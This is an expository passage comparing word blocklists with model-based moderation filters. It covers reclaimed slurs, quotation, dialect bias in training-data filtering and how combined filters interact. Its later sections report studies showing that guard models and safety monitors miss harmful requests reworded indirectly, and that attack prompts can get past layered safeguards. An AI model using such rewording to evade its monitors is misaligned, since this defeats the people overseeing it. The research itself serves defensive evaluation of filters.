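Ali and colleagues looked for similar words instead of similar posts. They started with 749 toxic words, computed a vector for each word in their collection from the contexts in which it appeared, and flagged words whose vectors were close to those of the toxic words. People then read all the flagged words and rejected 36%. The starting list needed cleaning first. For example, Hatebase listed "India" as a slur, and keeping it would have led the program to suggest the names of other countries.

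### Local vocabulary

General filters often do badly with local language. Singlish mixes English with Chinese, Malay and other languages, and has its own slang and abbreviations. *LionGuard 2*, a filter built for Singapore, reached an F1 score of 88 on a Singlish test, while six general filters from companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between 55 and 70. It also led on Chinese and Malay, but Google's filter and one of Meta's did better on Tamil.

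Vocabulary may not explain the whole gap, because the test used the same categories of harm as LionGuard 2's training data. A comparison within the project is more convincing. The same classifier had an average F1 of 80.3 when trained on comments from Singaporean websites but only 45.3 when trained on public English datasets. Training on both raised it only to 81.5.

Training on local comments that GPT-4o mini had translated into Malay and Tamil made performance worse, possibly because the translations softened the insults or got their meaning wrong. Translating an English blocklist would probably work no better, because the translated list would lack slang that has no English equivalent.

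### Does a list or a model adapt faster?

A good argument for blocklists is that a moderator can add a new term the day they identify it, whereas a trained classifier needs new examples first.

Retraining a filter can be quick. LionGuard 2 retrains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor because it keeps a large language-processing model fixed and trains only a small classifier on top. Collecting and labelling examples takes longer, and a term that appeared yesterday may have only a handful, whereas a blocklist needs only the term. The team also has to test the filter again after retraining, as it does after rewording a model's instructions.

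A moderator can add a term and its coded meaning to a language model's instructions. The same information helped GPT-4 separate coded from ordinary uses in Kruk and colleagues' test. Somebody still has to maintain a list of terms, but the model uses it as a glossary and decides each case from context. This would let the cocktail recipes through, but the list would no longer be a floor, because it would not block anything by itself.

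A blocklist works better when a new term has no innocent meaning, as with many invented insults. Even then, new variants can appear faster than moderators can add them. In de Kock and colleagues' study, an expert confirmed 1,401 Incels words, 570 of which contained one of seven fragments, such as "cel", "maxx" or "oid". Listing the fragments would catch future compounds that contain them, but "cel" also matches "cancel" and "excellent", and "oid" matches "avoid".

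Blocking an ordinary word for a short time can also make sense. If players in an online game start using a harmless word to harass someone, moderators might accept a week of false positives to stop it. The entry should have an expiry date, because otherwise the list will keep blocking the word after the harassers have moved on.

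## Harmless text that blocklists stop: quotation, reclaimed slurs and dialect

Coded terms cause false positives because they also have innocent meanings. Even a list containing only unmistakable slurs causes false positives, because people often write slurs without abusing anyone. A historian quotes one, a newspaper reports that a politician used one, and a victim of harassment repeats what somebody shouted. Some people use a slur for their own group, with pride or affection. Each of these texts is an exception to purity, the condition that harmless texts contain no listed words.

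### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to hostile language. Its examples of writing that has to mention harmful words include journalism, research, teaching, court documents, personal testimony and counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful or false statements).

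A chatbot's answers often contain mentions of this kind, because users ask what a word means, why a post broke a forum's rules, or how *Huckleberry Finn* treats race. They also paste in text for the chatbot to translate, summarise or proofread. Nobody seems to have counted what share of the slurs in chatbots' answers are mentions. The share is probably high, since a chatbot trained to be polite seldom abuses anyone. If so, a list of slurs would have low precision on chatbots' answers.

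Other harmless matches come from words with two unrelated meanings. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, found "bitch" many times in a collection of historical newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or other animal. "Fag" is British slang for a cigarette as well as a homophobic slur. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected a post about smoking 20 fags at once, and Perspective API gave it an identity-attack score of at least 0.7.

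A developer could exempt listed words inside quotation marks. This would help with formal writing, but Gligorić and colleagues note that people often leave the marks out online. Abusers could also easily get around the list by putting quotation marks around any slur.

Trained filters also make mistakes with mentions. Gligorić and colleagues tested several on hateful statements and on experts' replies opposing them. In one reply, an expert explains that the charge that Jews are born greedy comes from medieval stereotypes. The table shows how often some of the filters misclassified each kind of text.

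| Filter | Replies flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective API (toxicity score) | 20% | 37% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The sample was small, so each figure could be off by five to ten percentage points. The models are also old. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of replies to hate speech and misinformation when it had also failed a separate question about whether the text used or mentioned the harmful words. It wrongly flagged 5% of the other replies. Explaining the use-mention distinction in the instructions reduced the errors.

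A blocklist would pass both the claim that Jews are born greedy and a reply disputing it, because neither contains a listed word. It blocks counterspeech mainly when the reply repeats a slur. It therefore wrongly blocks fewer replies to implicit abuse than a classifier does, but only because it also lets the abuse through.

### Reclaimed slurs

"Queer" was once mainly an insult, and many people now use it as an ordinary word for themselves. Other slurs are at earlier stages of the same change, and whether they offend often depends on who is speaking.

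Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much the speaker's identity affects whether a sentence containing a slur is judged harmful. They picked 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Each tweet contained a slur, didn't seem hostile and scored high on a toxicity classifier. They replaced the slur in each tweet with each of eight anti-LGBTQ slurs in turn. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged whether each sentence would be harmful coming from a member of the targeted group, and whether it would be harmful coming from an outsider.

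The annotators considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful if written by a member and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider. A blocklist containing the eight slurs would stop every sentence in both cases, so its precision would be 15.5% for members and 82.4% for outsiders.

Part of this gap comes from the definition of harm that the annotators were given. Most of its criteria, including using a slur as an insult, applied only to people outside the group. A group member's post counted as harmful only if it made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system such as sexism. People judging the posts without this definition might have seen a smaller difference.

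Dorn and colleagues gave the same sentences to two toxicity classifiers and three language models. Without information about the author, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the sentences that were harmful even when a group member wrote them, with a precision of 18%. It was barely more selective than a blocklist, which would have caught 100% with a precision of 15.5%. Some sentences made it clear that the author belonged to the group, for example by ending "some of us are actually really dumb". On these, all five systems had a precision between 4% and 8%, partly because very few of the sentences were harmful.

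The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements, but at least 19% of the variation in the language models' scores when the models had no information about the author. Like a blocklist, the models were reacting partly to the word itself. Telling them that a member had written the post helped only a little. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised precision to 31% for GPT-3.5 and from 19% to 40% for Meta's Llama-2.

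A filter usually receives only the text, so it can't know who wrote a post or who was meant to read it. Human moderators can sometimes check the author's profile or earlier messages, but a post can be harmful even if its author belongs to the group the slur targets, because members can insult each other too. When Dorn and colleagues' annotators judged a member's post harmful, the author was usually applying the slur to somebody else.

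### When members of the group disagree

Chance and colleagues asked 21 people to judge 300 posts that contained the n-word, the b-word or a homophobic slur they call the f-word. About half of the posts came from Twitter and the rest from existing datasets, mainly DynaHate. Each annotator belonged to a community that had reclaimed the word they were judging. The questions included whether a post used the slur in a reclaimed way and whether the annotator would want a filter to report it as hate speech.

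The annotators' agreement was low. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.05 and 0.18 on whether the use was reclaimed, and between 0.19 and 0.33 on whether it was derogatory. Researchers usually want about 0.8. One annotator thought a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" was a reference to Beyoncé, who made an album called *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense, and they classified it in opposite ways.

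Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed much more often, perhaps because they had a detailed definition of harm. Chance and colleagues recruited through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, so their annotators had more in common than a random sample of these communities would. People with less in common might disagree even more.

The annotators generally wanted a filter to report fewer posts with the n-word or the f-word if a member of the targeted group had written them. Chance and colleagues compared the share of annotators who would report each post with its score from Perspective API. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.14 when the annotators assumed the writer was an outsider and 0.42 when they assumed a member. Perspective effectively treated every author as an outsider, and it scored no post containing the n-word below 0.40. For the b-word, which is now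 common in mainstream speech, its scores were slightly closer to the annotators' views of members' posts.

### Newer moderation systems

Chance and Chang later ran the same 300 posts through eight newer systems, four of them general language models and four built for moderation. The majority of annotators judged that about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way. The systems' agreement with that majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero.

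WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use of the three slurs and nearly every derogatory one. A blocklist of those slurs would flag almost exactly the same posts, and 59% of its matches would be reclaimed uses. Llama Guard 3 mostly put reclaimed and derogatory posts in the same category, hate.

A system that labelled every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when their instructions defined reclaimed and derogatory use. The same definitions made two other models worse. The researchers added a sentence to the policy for Google's ShieldGemma saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's average estimate that a post broke the policy fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. It flagged fewer reclaimed posts but became more likely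 to miss real abuse.

The test was unfair to some of these systems. The annotators assumed that a member had written each post when they judged whether a use was reclaimed, but the moderation models were not given this information. WildGuard was also designed to check requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. The systems date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better, but no model can recover information about the author that isn't in the text. Chance and Chang recommend sending decisions that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers.

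### Can a chatbot use a reclaimed slur?

Chance and colleagues describe reclaimed slurs as a source of solidarity, identity and shared experience. A chatbot isn't Black or gay, and nobody has discriminated against it for being either. It can play a character who is, but few people would accept that as a reason for a stranger to use the word. It makes sense to treat a chatbot as an outsider whenever it speaks for itself.

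One possible exception is a chatbot that a community builds for its own members and wants to talk as they do. The people who run it would then be giving the permission, but other members might well object, given how much Chance and colleagues' annotators disagreed.

If a chatbot is an outsider, the 82.4% figure is the closest available guide to how people would judge its use of slurs, though Dorn and colleagues asked about human authors. Five kinds of use by outsiders were less likely to be harmful: quoting a slur, recalling an occasion when someone used it, opposing someone who used it, discussing the word, and discussing the identity of the group. Most of these are mentions, which chatbots often have good reason to write. Very little is lost by preventing a chatbot from calling its users slurs, but a blocklist that does this also prevents it from quoting or explaining them, which is a much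 greater loss.

Proper names cause similar errors. A blocklist could stop an answer about the Dyke March, a lesbian demonstration held in many cities, or a recommendation for Breakfast Bitch, an American restaurant.

A chatbot also writes on behalf of users, such as when it edits a gay user's speech for a Pride event or writes dialogue for a novel. The relevant speaker is then the user or the character. The developer usually can't check whether users belong to the group they claim to, but a model-based filter can at least take the request into account.

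### What a blocklist removed from training data

The largest study of harmless text that a blocklist stopped examined training data, not chatbots' answers. Dodge and colleagues studied C4, a set of web pages that Google had filtered with Shutterstock's blocklist to train T5. They rebuilt the dataset without the blocklist to see what it had removed.

The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%. Those pages contained about 42 billion of the 198 billion words and punctuation marks, or 21%. The average removed page was about 1,400 words long, compared with about 430 for a page that stayed. Long pages, like long answers, are more likely to contain a listed word, so removing whole pages removes a larger share of the text than of the pages.

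Dodge and colleagues used a computer program to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69% may be harmful, because the researchers described the groups without reading every page.

Among the identity terms the researchers checked, words for sexual orientation were the most strongly linked to removal. The researchers read 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these inoffensive pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

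### Dialect in C4

The list's effect also depended heavily on dialect. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, with its own grammar and vocabulary. The table shows the share of pages the list removed from each of Dodge and colleagues' four categories.

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed |
| --- | --- |
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
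| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Dodge and colleagues sorted the pages by dialect, using a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. It had learned which words go with which dialect by combining the tweets with US census data on race and ethnicity. For each page, it estimated the probability of each dialect category, and Dodge and colleagues assigned the page to the most probable one. They didn't try to identify the race of the people who wrote the pages, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable.

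The classifier was trained on tweets, which are short and informal, while most web pages are longer and more formal. It also identifies a style of writing, not a group of people. It would almost certainly label a Black journalist's article in standard English as White-aligned, so the 42% is not the share of Black authors' pages that the list removed.

The classifier and the blocklist may not be independent either, because both rely on vocabulary. If a listed swear word is more common in tweets from mostly Black areas, the classifier is more likely to label a page containing it as AAE, and the blocklist removes the same page. That would inflate the 42%. Dodge and colleagues could have tested this by deleting the listed words from each page before classifying it.

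Another bias works in the opposite direction. C4 included only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), widely used language detectors are more likely to mistake AAE for another language. The detector therefore probably excluded some AAE pages before the blocklist was applied, and the 42% doesn't include them.

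After all the filters, only 0.07% of the pages in C4 were classed as AAE, or about 260,000 out of 365 million. Judging by the removal rate, there were about 440,000 before the blocklist. Dodge and colleagues argue that models trained on such data will work poorly for people from minority groups.

### Removing a page and stopping an answer

The C4 figures don't show how often a blocklist would stop a chatbot's answers, because web pages are in their authors' own language, while chatbots mostly write standard English unless someone asks for another style. The bias is more likely to appear when a user asks for song lyrics or fictional dialogue in AAE, or for help editing a text written in it.

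The chance of being stopped also depends on length. Suppose the AAE pages were about 500 words long, the dataset's average before the blocklist was applied, and listed words turned up at random. By the formula for long answers, a 42% removal rate would mean about one listed word in every 900. A 100-word answer in the same style would then have a 10% chance of being stopped, compared with just over 1% for one in White-aligned English. These estimates are rough because the length of the AAE pages is unknown and listed words tend to cluster.

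The two uses of a list also do different kinds of damage. A user whose answer is blocked knows that something went wrong and can rephrase the question or complain, but the author of a web page left out of a training dataset never finds out. Leaving out such pages later harms other people, because the model has been trained on too little writing like theirs.

### Comparing filters for training data

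Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters that developers have used on training data. They tested the filters on five samples of web pages, which contained an average of about 128,000 mentions of people with Wikipedia pages. They recorded the share of mentions that each filter removed, by gender and by whether the person was Western or "post-colonial", meaning from a formerly colonised country or from a minority such as African Americans.

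| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutterstock's list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity Check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
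| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Shutterstock's list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women, nearly twice the share for Western men. Much of this may be intentional, since the Western women whose mentions the list and the other harm filters removed most often were pornographic actors. The FastText and Profanity Check classifiers removed mentions of women even more disproportionately than the list did, though they removed less overall. The differences were negligible for Perspective API.

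The most frequent matches show how many false positives such lists can produce. For Shutterstock's list, they were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence in the test mentioned a named person, so some of the matches for "dick" were probably people called Dick. For Hatebase, the five most frequent included "slave", "blacks", "married to" and "of white", even though Stranisci and Hardmeier used a version that Davidson and colleagues had already refined.

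The classifiers disagreed with each other almost as much as the lists did. Profanity Check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged. The last two filters in the table are meant to keep well-written pages and don't look for abuse. The one based on Wikipedia kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the harm filters flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't have people judge which of the removed sentences were harmful, so their study shows whom each filter removes but not how often the removals were justified.

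Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, filter documents using a language model trained on unfiltered text. They write a short hateful sentence, and the model estimates how likely that sentence is to follow each document. If it is very likely, the filter removes the document, on the theory that the document expresses similar views. They used this filter after a blocklist, from which they had first deleted identity terms such as "asian" and "canadian".

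Eleven of their colleagues then read samples of the documents. Of those the model-based filter proposed to remove, 9.4% were harmful, 5.9% were counterspeech or factual writing about sensitive subjects, and 83% were harmless in other ways. Of those it proposed to keep, 0.7% were harmful and 0.8% were counterspeech or factual writing. The filter was useful for finding harm, since harmful documents were 14 times as common among the proposed removals as among the rest. But about nine in ten of the proposed removals were wrong, and the filter was especially likely to remove writing that discussed or opposed hate.

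Ngo and colleagues also trained two small models, one on unfiltered text and one on text filtered with the blocklist. In a standard test, the first correctly predicted the last word of 49.0% of passages and the second 46.2%. Leaving out test passages that contained listed words didn't close the gap, so the blocklist seems to have removed useful text of other kinds.

### Dialect bias in trained filters

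Replacing a blocklist with a classifier doesn't necessarily remove dialect bias, because the classifier learns from people's judgements. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that features of African American English (AAE) were correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in AAE, or by people who identified as African American, as they were to label other tweets offensive. When the researchers told annotators that a tweet was in AAE, or asked them to think about the author's likely race, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

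The cause is partly the same as for reclaimed slurs. An annotator who doesn't speak AAE may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult, and a classifier trained on thousands of such labels learns to treat the style itself as a warning sign. Keyword searches could make this worse if they collect many AAE tweets that use listed words casually.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested whether the problem persists in filters for image generators, which check the written description before or while the system makes a picture. They started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless descriptions in standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other varieties. The three filters were NSFW-T and LatentGuard, which are open and built by other researchers, and OpenAI's moderation service.

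| Variety of English | Harmless descriptions flagged by NSFW-T | Harmless descriptions flagged by LatentGuard | Harmful descriptions caught by OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

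In one pair, a harmless description of a boy jumping on a skateboard scored 0.05 on NSFW-T, and the African American English version scored 0.92. OpenAI's service flagged almost no harmless descriptions in any variety, but it caught slightly fewer harmful ones in most of the rewritten versions than in the originals.

To check whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard versions. They added enough errors to make each description differ from the original as much as the dialect version did, as measured by a model that compares meaning. The share of harmless descriptions that NSFW-T flagged changed by less than half a percentage point, so it was probably reacting to the dialects themselves. For LatentGuard, typing errors had about as much effect on harmless descriptions as the dialects did.

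More varied training data nearly fixed the problem in one experiment. A filter that Kim and colleagues trained only on standard English flagged harmless descriptions in the other varieties at rates that differed by an average of 11.5 points. When 1% of the training data came from the other varieties, the gap almost disappeared. The test may have been too easy, because the same language model wrote the dialect versions used in training and testing. No native speakers checked them, and Kim and colleagues don't claim they represent how any community speaks.

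Blocklists have an advantage here because they are biased against a dialect only through the words they contain, which a developer can find and remove. Grammar and spelling such as "sittin' on them wrinkled sheets" raised NSFW-T's score for a photograph of an unmade bed from 0.07 to 0.69, but no blocklist would match that phrase. The bias can still be large, as the C4 figures suggest, because casual swearing and reclaimed slurs are part of how some people talk. One of the AAE rewrites describes a boy as "tired as hell" where the original had "exhausted", which would trigger a list containing "hell".

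### Audiences who may not want the word at all

A developer might reply that some readers shouldn't see a slur even in quotation marks. A company that makes a homework helper for eight-year-olds may not want it to print the n-word in any context, including a history lesson. An answer that quotes the word isn't a false positive for that company, because its rule covers the word itself, whether or not the use is abusive. A blocklist can enforce such a rule almost perfectly, except when the spelling is disguised.

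Adults may also prefer not to see slurs in full. Dorn and colleagues' annotators were more often unsure about slurs used by outsiders than about those used by group members, and much of that uncertainty concerned quotation and discussion. Chance and colleagues avoid printing slurs in full, writing "n-word" instead.

That convention suggests a better response than blocking the answer. A child who asks what a slur means needs an explanation, and a chatbot can give one without writing the word out. The developer could tell the model to do this, and if a listed slur still appears, the system could mask it or ask the model to rewrite the answer.

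This argument covers a short list of words that the audience doesn't need to see. It doesn't justify Shutterstock's full list, which contains "sex" and would stop answers about puberty. It also depends on the audience, so the company that runs the homework helper can choose the words better than the company that supplies the model. Historians, moderators, novelists and lawyers use general chatbots, and many of them need the exact word.

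## What a blocklist adds to a model-based filter

A company might accept a blocklist that blocks some quotations and reclaimed slurs if it also catches abuse that the model-based filter misses. How much the blocklist adds depends on how the company combines the two filters and how often both miss the same texts.

### Veto, gate and signal

A system with a veto blocks a text if either filter flags it. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes such a system for Nvidia's video-generating models. A guard model and a keyword search both check each prompt, and the system rejects the whole prompt if the search finds a blocklisted word. The search first reduces words to their dictionary forms, so an entry for "idiot" also matches "idiots".

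As in the first chatbot example, a veto's recall is the model's recall plus the list's marginal recall. Its false positive rate is likewise the model's rate plus the list's marginal rate, which is the share of harmless texts that the list blocks and the model would pass.

With a gate, the model sees only the texts that the list flags, and the system blocks a text only if the model agrees. This saves money because the model runs on few texts, but the system can't catch abuse that the list misses. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (Yu, Chen and Wang, 2026) used a gate to look for exaggerated wording, such as false urgency, in 13,060 posts by influencers. Its list of English and Chinese phrase patterns kept 86% of the posts from reaching the language model. Compared with the judgements of two human annotators, the system had a precision of 71% for emotionally loaded language but a recall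 of only 38%.

A gate's misses are also hard to notice, because nothing checks the texts that the list lets through. Yu and colleagues found errors in their first patterns that they couldn't have seen in the final results. Fixing those errors raised the system's F1 score from 0.24 to 0.52.

When the blocklist serves as a signal, the model receives every text, along with a note of any listed words in it, and makes the final decision. Yu and colleagues did something similar for the posts that passed their gate. When a post matched several strong patterns, they gave the model the matching phrases and asked it to check the suggested labels. When the evidence was weaker, they withheld the matches so that the model wouldn't rely on them too much. The recall of a signal can't be calculated from a formula because it depends on how the model uses the note.

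| Arrangement | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto | model's recall + marginal recall | model's rate + marginal false positive rate |
| Gate | list's recall − marginal recall | list's rate − marginal false positive rate |
| Signal | depends on the model | depends on the model |

The formulas for the gate subtract the marginal rates because a gate blocks only what both filters flag. Only the veto provides a floor.

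### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are abusive. The model-based filter catches 90 of these, and the blocklist catches 25, 24 of which the model also catches. Among the 9,900 harmless outputs, the model wrongly flags 99 and the blocklist wrongly flags 100, including 21 that both flag.

| Arrangement | Abusive outputs blocked | Harmless outputs blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
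| Model alone | 90 | 99 |
| List alone | 25 | 100 |
| Veto | 91 | 178 |
| Gate | 24 | 21 |

The list's veto catches one of the ten abusive outputs that the model missed. The list catches a quarter of abuse in general, so it would catch 2.5 of the ten on average if its misses were independent of the model's. It catches fewer because most abuse that contains listed words is easy for the model to recognise.

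The veto also blocks 79 harmless outputs that the model would have passed, so each extra catch costs 79 wrongful blocks. That is worth it only if letting one abusive output through does more than 79 times as much harm as blocking one harmless output. In general, a veto breaks even when

*a* × *m* × *V* = (1 − *a*) × *f* × *C*

Here *a* is the share of outputs that are abusive, *m* is the marginal recall and *f* is the marginal false positive rate. *V* is the harm an abusive output does if it gets through, and *C* is the harm of blocking a harmless one. The list is worth adding when the left side is larger.

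When abuse is rarer, the blocklist wrongly blocks more outputs for each extra abusive one it catches. If only one output in 1,000 were abusive and the other rates stayed the same, it would wrongly block about 800 outputs per extra catch.

*V* and *C* depend on the product and on the word. A company that makes an app for young children may think one slur is worse than 79 interrupted answers, but few companies would say the same about a swear word in a writing assistant. A developer can also apply the condition to each entry separately and remove those that fail it, which would leave a shorter list that does less damage.

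### Insurance against a broken model

If the model failed completely, the list in this example would catch 25 abusive outputs instead of adding one.

Suppose the model fails on 1% of outputs, letting everything through, and works normally on the rest. On average, the list then adds 1.24 catches per 10,000 outputs (99% of 1 plus 1% of 25). It also blocks about 79 harmless outputs that the model would have passed. That is 64 wrongful blocks per extra catch, compared with 79 if the model never failed. The improvement is small because the list still wrongly blocks harmless outputs during the 99% of the time when the model works.

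A company could instead switch the list on only when the model returns no verdict, for example because its server is down. The list would then block four harmless outputs for every abusive one it caught. This fallback wouldn't help when the model returns the wrong verdict, such as when someone has tricked it.

### Correlated errors

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for what two filters both miss. If one misses a share *p* of abusive texts and the other a share *q*, the share that gets past both is

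*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The first term is what both filters would miss if their misses were independent. In the second, *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent.

In the worked example, *p* is 0.10 for the model and *q* is 0.75 for the list. Independent filters would both miss 7.5% of the abuse, but these two both miss 9%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12. That correlation removes more than half of the expected gain. It couldn't exceed 0.19 even if the list caught nothing that the model missed, because the list misses so much more than the model does. A small correlation between a blocklist and a good model is therefore no evidence that the list adds much.

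Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that people mix up three questions when they ask whether safeguards fail together:

- **Can an attacker get the same harmful request past each safeguard separately?** The attacker may use different wording each time. For a blocklist the answer is nearly always yes, because most hostile ideas can be put in unlisted words.
- **Do both safeguards miss the same text?** The formula needs this answer, and so does marginal recall.
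- **How often does an attacker beat the whole system?** The answers to the other questions don't settle this, because safeguards that run one after another can change what the later ones see, and the attacker can adapt to the combination.

Researchers tested seven safeguards against prompts designed to get harmful answers from language models. None was a word list. No two safeguards failed together measurably more often than two runs of the same attack succeeded together with no safeguard in place, and much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. One guard model provided nearly all the protection. Combining the safeguards' individual results predicted that the whole system would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the assembled system refused 83%.

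### Wording that fools several filters at once

Guard models and blocklists may miss the same texts because both rely on vocabulary. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that guard models often depend too much on keywords that happened to correlate with harmful examples in their training data. The models' performance dropped sharply when the keywords changed.

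*The Illusion of Intent* reports a similar weakness in linear probes, simple classifiers that detect harmful prompts from a language model's internal activity. The probes ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one until the researchers removed the telltale words. After that, they ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one less than 10% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

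Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested how much explicit wording matters by writing 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions. Human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Google's Gemma 4 model answered 340 of the indirect versions and 12 of the blunt ones.

The guard models were weakest on the indirect versions. Karne set each one to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

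| Guard model | Indirect requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Karne also tested three monitors that read Gemma's internal activity, making seven in all. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed requests together more often than independent monitors would have. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered softer versions. The best single monitor let 153 of these through. The best pair, used as a veto, let 108 through, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. When Karne set the best single monitor to flag 1.8% as well, it let 116 through. Most of the pair's apparent advantage came from flagging more text, which doesn't require a second filter.

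The same comparison is a fair test for a blocklist. A developer willing to accept 79 more wrongful blocks could instead lower the model's threshold until it added that many. In the worked example, lowering the threshold would be better if it caught more than one extra abusive output.

Karne tested the monitors on prompts rather than chatbots' outputs, and none of them was a word list. A word list would probably overlap even more with the guard models on blunt requests, which most of those models already catch, and add little on indirect ones. Training helped far more, and Qwen3Guard's recall on requests that Gemma answers rose from 24% to 89% after Karne trained it on harmful and harmless requests in all three kinds of wording.

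### How closely lists and guard models agree

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, the 2026 audit of data filters and guard models, compared both kinds of filter on the same text. The researchers took about 103,000 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and picked out sentences that mention gender, whether someone is transgender, or a country or nationality.

The tests covered four filters that developers have used to clean training data: Shutterstock's list, Davidson and colleagues' refined version of Hatebase, and two trained classifiers, the Dolma project's and HateBERT. They also covered three guard models of about the same size, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge.

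The audit measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is again chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutterstock's list | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| MD-Judge | 0.34 | | 0.60 |

Shutterstock's list agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard more closely than Llama Guard did, although Llama Guard is an eight-billion-parameter language model and the list has a few hundred entries. Hatebase and the two classifiers agreed only weakly with all three guard models.

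The auditors take this as evidence that guard models rely on the same words as a blocklist. That may be partly right, but Shutterstock's list is mostly sexual vocabulary, and guard models have rules against sexual content. On web pages, where pornography and escort advertisements are common, a list and a model could agree because both correctly recognise sexual text. The result provides little evidence about abuse, which Hatebase covers.

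The guard models also flagged content that no list in the audit was meant to find. Among the 257,210 sentences that none of the four list and classifier filters had flagged, each guard model flagged between 1.5% and 4.2%. About two thirds of Llama Guard's flags on these sentences concerned intellectual property or privacy. Three quarters of MD-Judge's flags (2,948 sentences) were for toxicity or for how the sentence represented a group.

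### Which groups the filters flag

The audit also recorded how often each system flagged sentences about different groups. The table covers the two lists and the three guard models, and includes only sentences that at least one of the four data filters had already flagged.

| Sentences mentioning | Shutterstock's list | Hatebase | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
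| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The guard models flagged very few of the sentences that the filters had passed, so Llama Guard probably flags much less than 38% of all sentences about transgender people.

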